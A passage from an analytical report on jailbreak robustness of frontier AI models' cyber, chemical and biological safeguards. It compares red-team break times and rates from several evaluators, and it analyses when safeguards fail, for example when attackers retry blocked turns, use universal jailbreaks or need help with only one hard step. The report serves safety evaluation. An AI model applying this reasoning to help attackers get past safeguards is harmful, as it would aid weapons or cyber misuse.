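Cyber safeguards have probably improved since 2025, when Davies could break a model's safeguards against non-biological harms in about 10 minutes. AISI took six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, about as long as it had taken to break the biology safeguards of the better-defended models the year before. But the 10-minute figure covered a mixture of harms, so it is an uncertain baseline for cyber.

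Gray Swan publishes some of the clearest figures on chemistry. All three models in its table broke less often in chemistry than in biology. That might mean the chemical safeguards were stronger, or just that the chemistry requests were more obviously harmful and so easier to refuse. AISI's published times cover biology and cyber, and OpenAI mostly reports chemistry together with biology, so there is no public estimate of how many hours an expert would need to break a leading model's chemical safeguards.

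Anthropic and OpenAI did much better than Google and xAI in FAR.AI's test. Gray Swan's newer results show a smaller gap between OpenAI and Google, with attacks breaking Gemini 4 Neon about four times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra in chemistry and twice as often in biology. Google may have caught up somewhat, since SecureBio also measured a large increase in Gemini's refusals in July. But FAR.AI compared prices and Gray Swan compared break rates, so the gap could look smaller partly because the two tests measured different things.

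Safeguards can also differ in strength between models from the same company. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna refused about 74% of biology jailbreaks, compared with 97% for Astra on the same test. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models, or even across products that use the same model.

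FAR.AI argues that these differences make the industry only as safe as the model with the weakest safeguards, because an attacker refused by one model will try another. This is true of any help available from a model that costs $58 to break, but not of work that only the most capable models can do.

### Whether a "break" would help a real attacker

A grader usually counts a safeguard as broken when the model gives an answer it should have withheld. AISI warns that compliance "may not be indicative of risk", because it doesn't show that the answer was accurate or that a novice could use it. AISI's own universal jailbreaks meet a higher standard, since they produced answers nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model.

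Measuring how much a jailbroken model helps an attacker is easier in cyber than in biology. OpenAI's jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol solved real tasks in CyberGym, so its score measures useful help directly, whereas graders of biological answers have to judge the text.

OpenAI also argues that a serious attack takes a long series of successful requests, so it worries much less about a single bad answer than about a universal jailbreak. In cyber, it says, meaningful help takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and if every turn needs its own jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker "increases exponentially".

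OpenAI's argument holds only if blocks have lasting consequences, such as a ban, a stricter setting or a loss of quality as the attacker works around them. Suppose a project takes 100 turns and each has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards. If one block ends the project, the chance of finishing is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. If the attacker can retry a blocked turn, the project takes about 111 turns instead of 100, and the safeguards have achieved very little. A universal jailbreak weakens the argument further by raising the chance of getting past the safeguards on every turn at once, as AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 did for long cyber tasks.

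The number of steps an attacker must complete also offers less protection against people who need help with only a few. A trained scientist may be stuck on a single step and would recognise a good answer on sight. For that person, one successful attack could be enough, and a success rate of 2.9% per attempt is not low. An average over many requests hides these cases, so benchmarks could separately report how often attacks succeed on the few requests that experts consider the hardest steps, without naming those requests.
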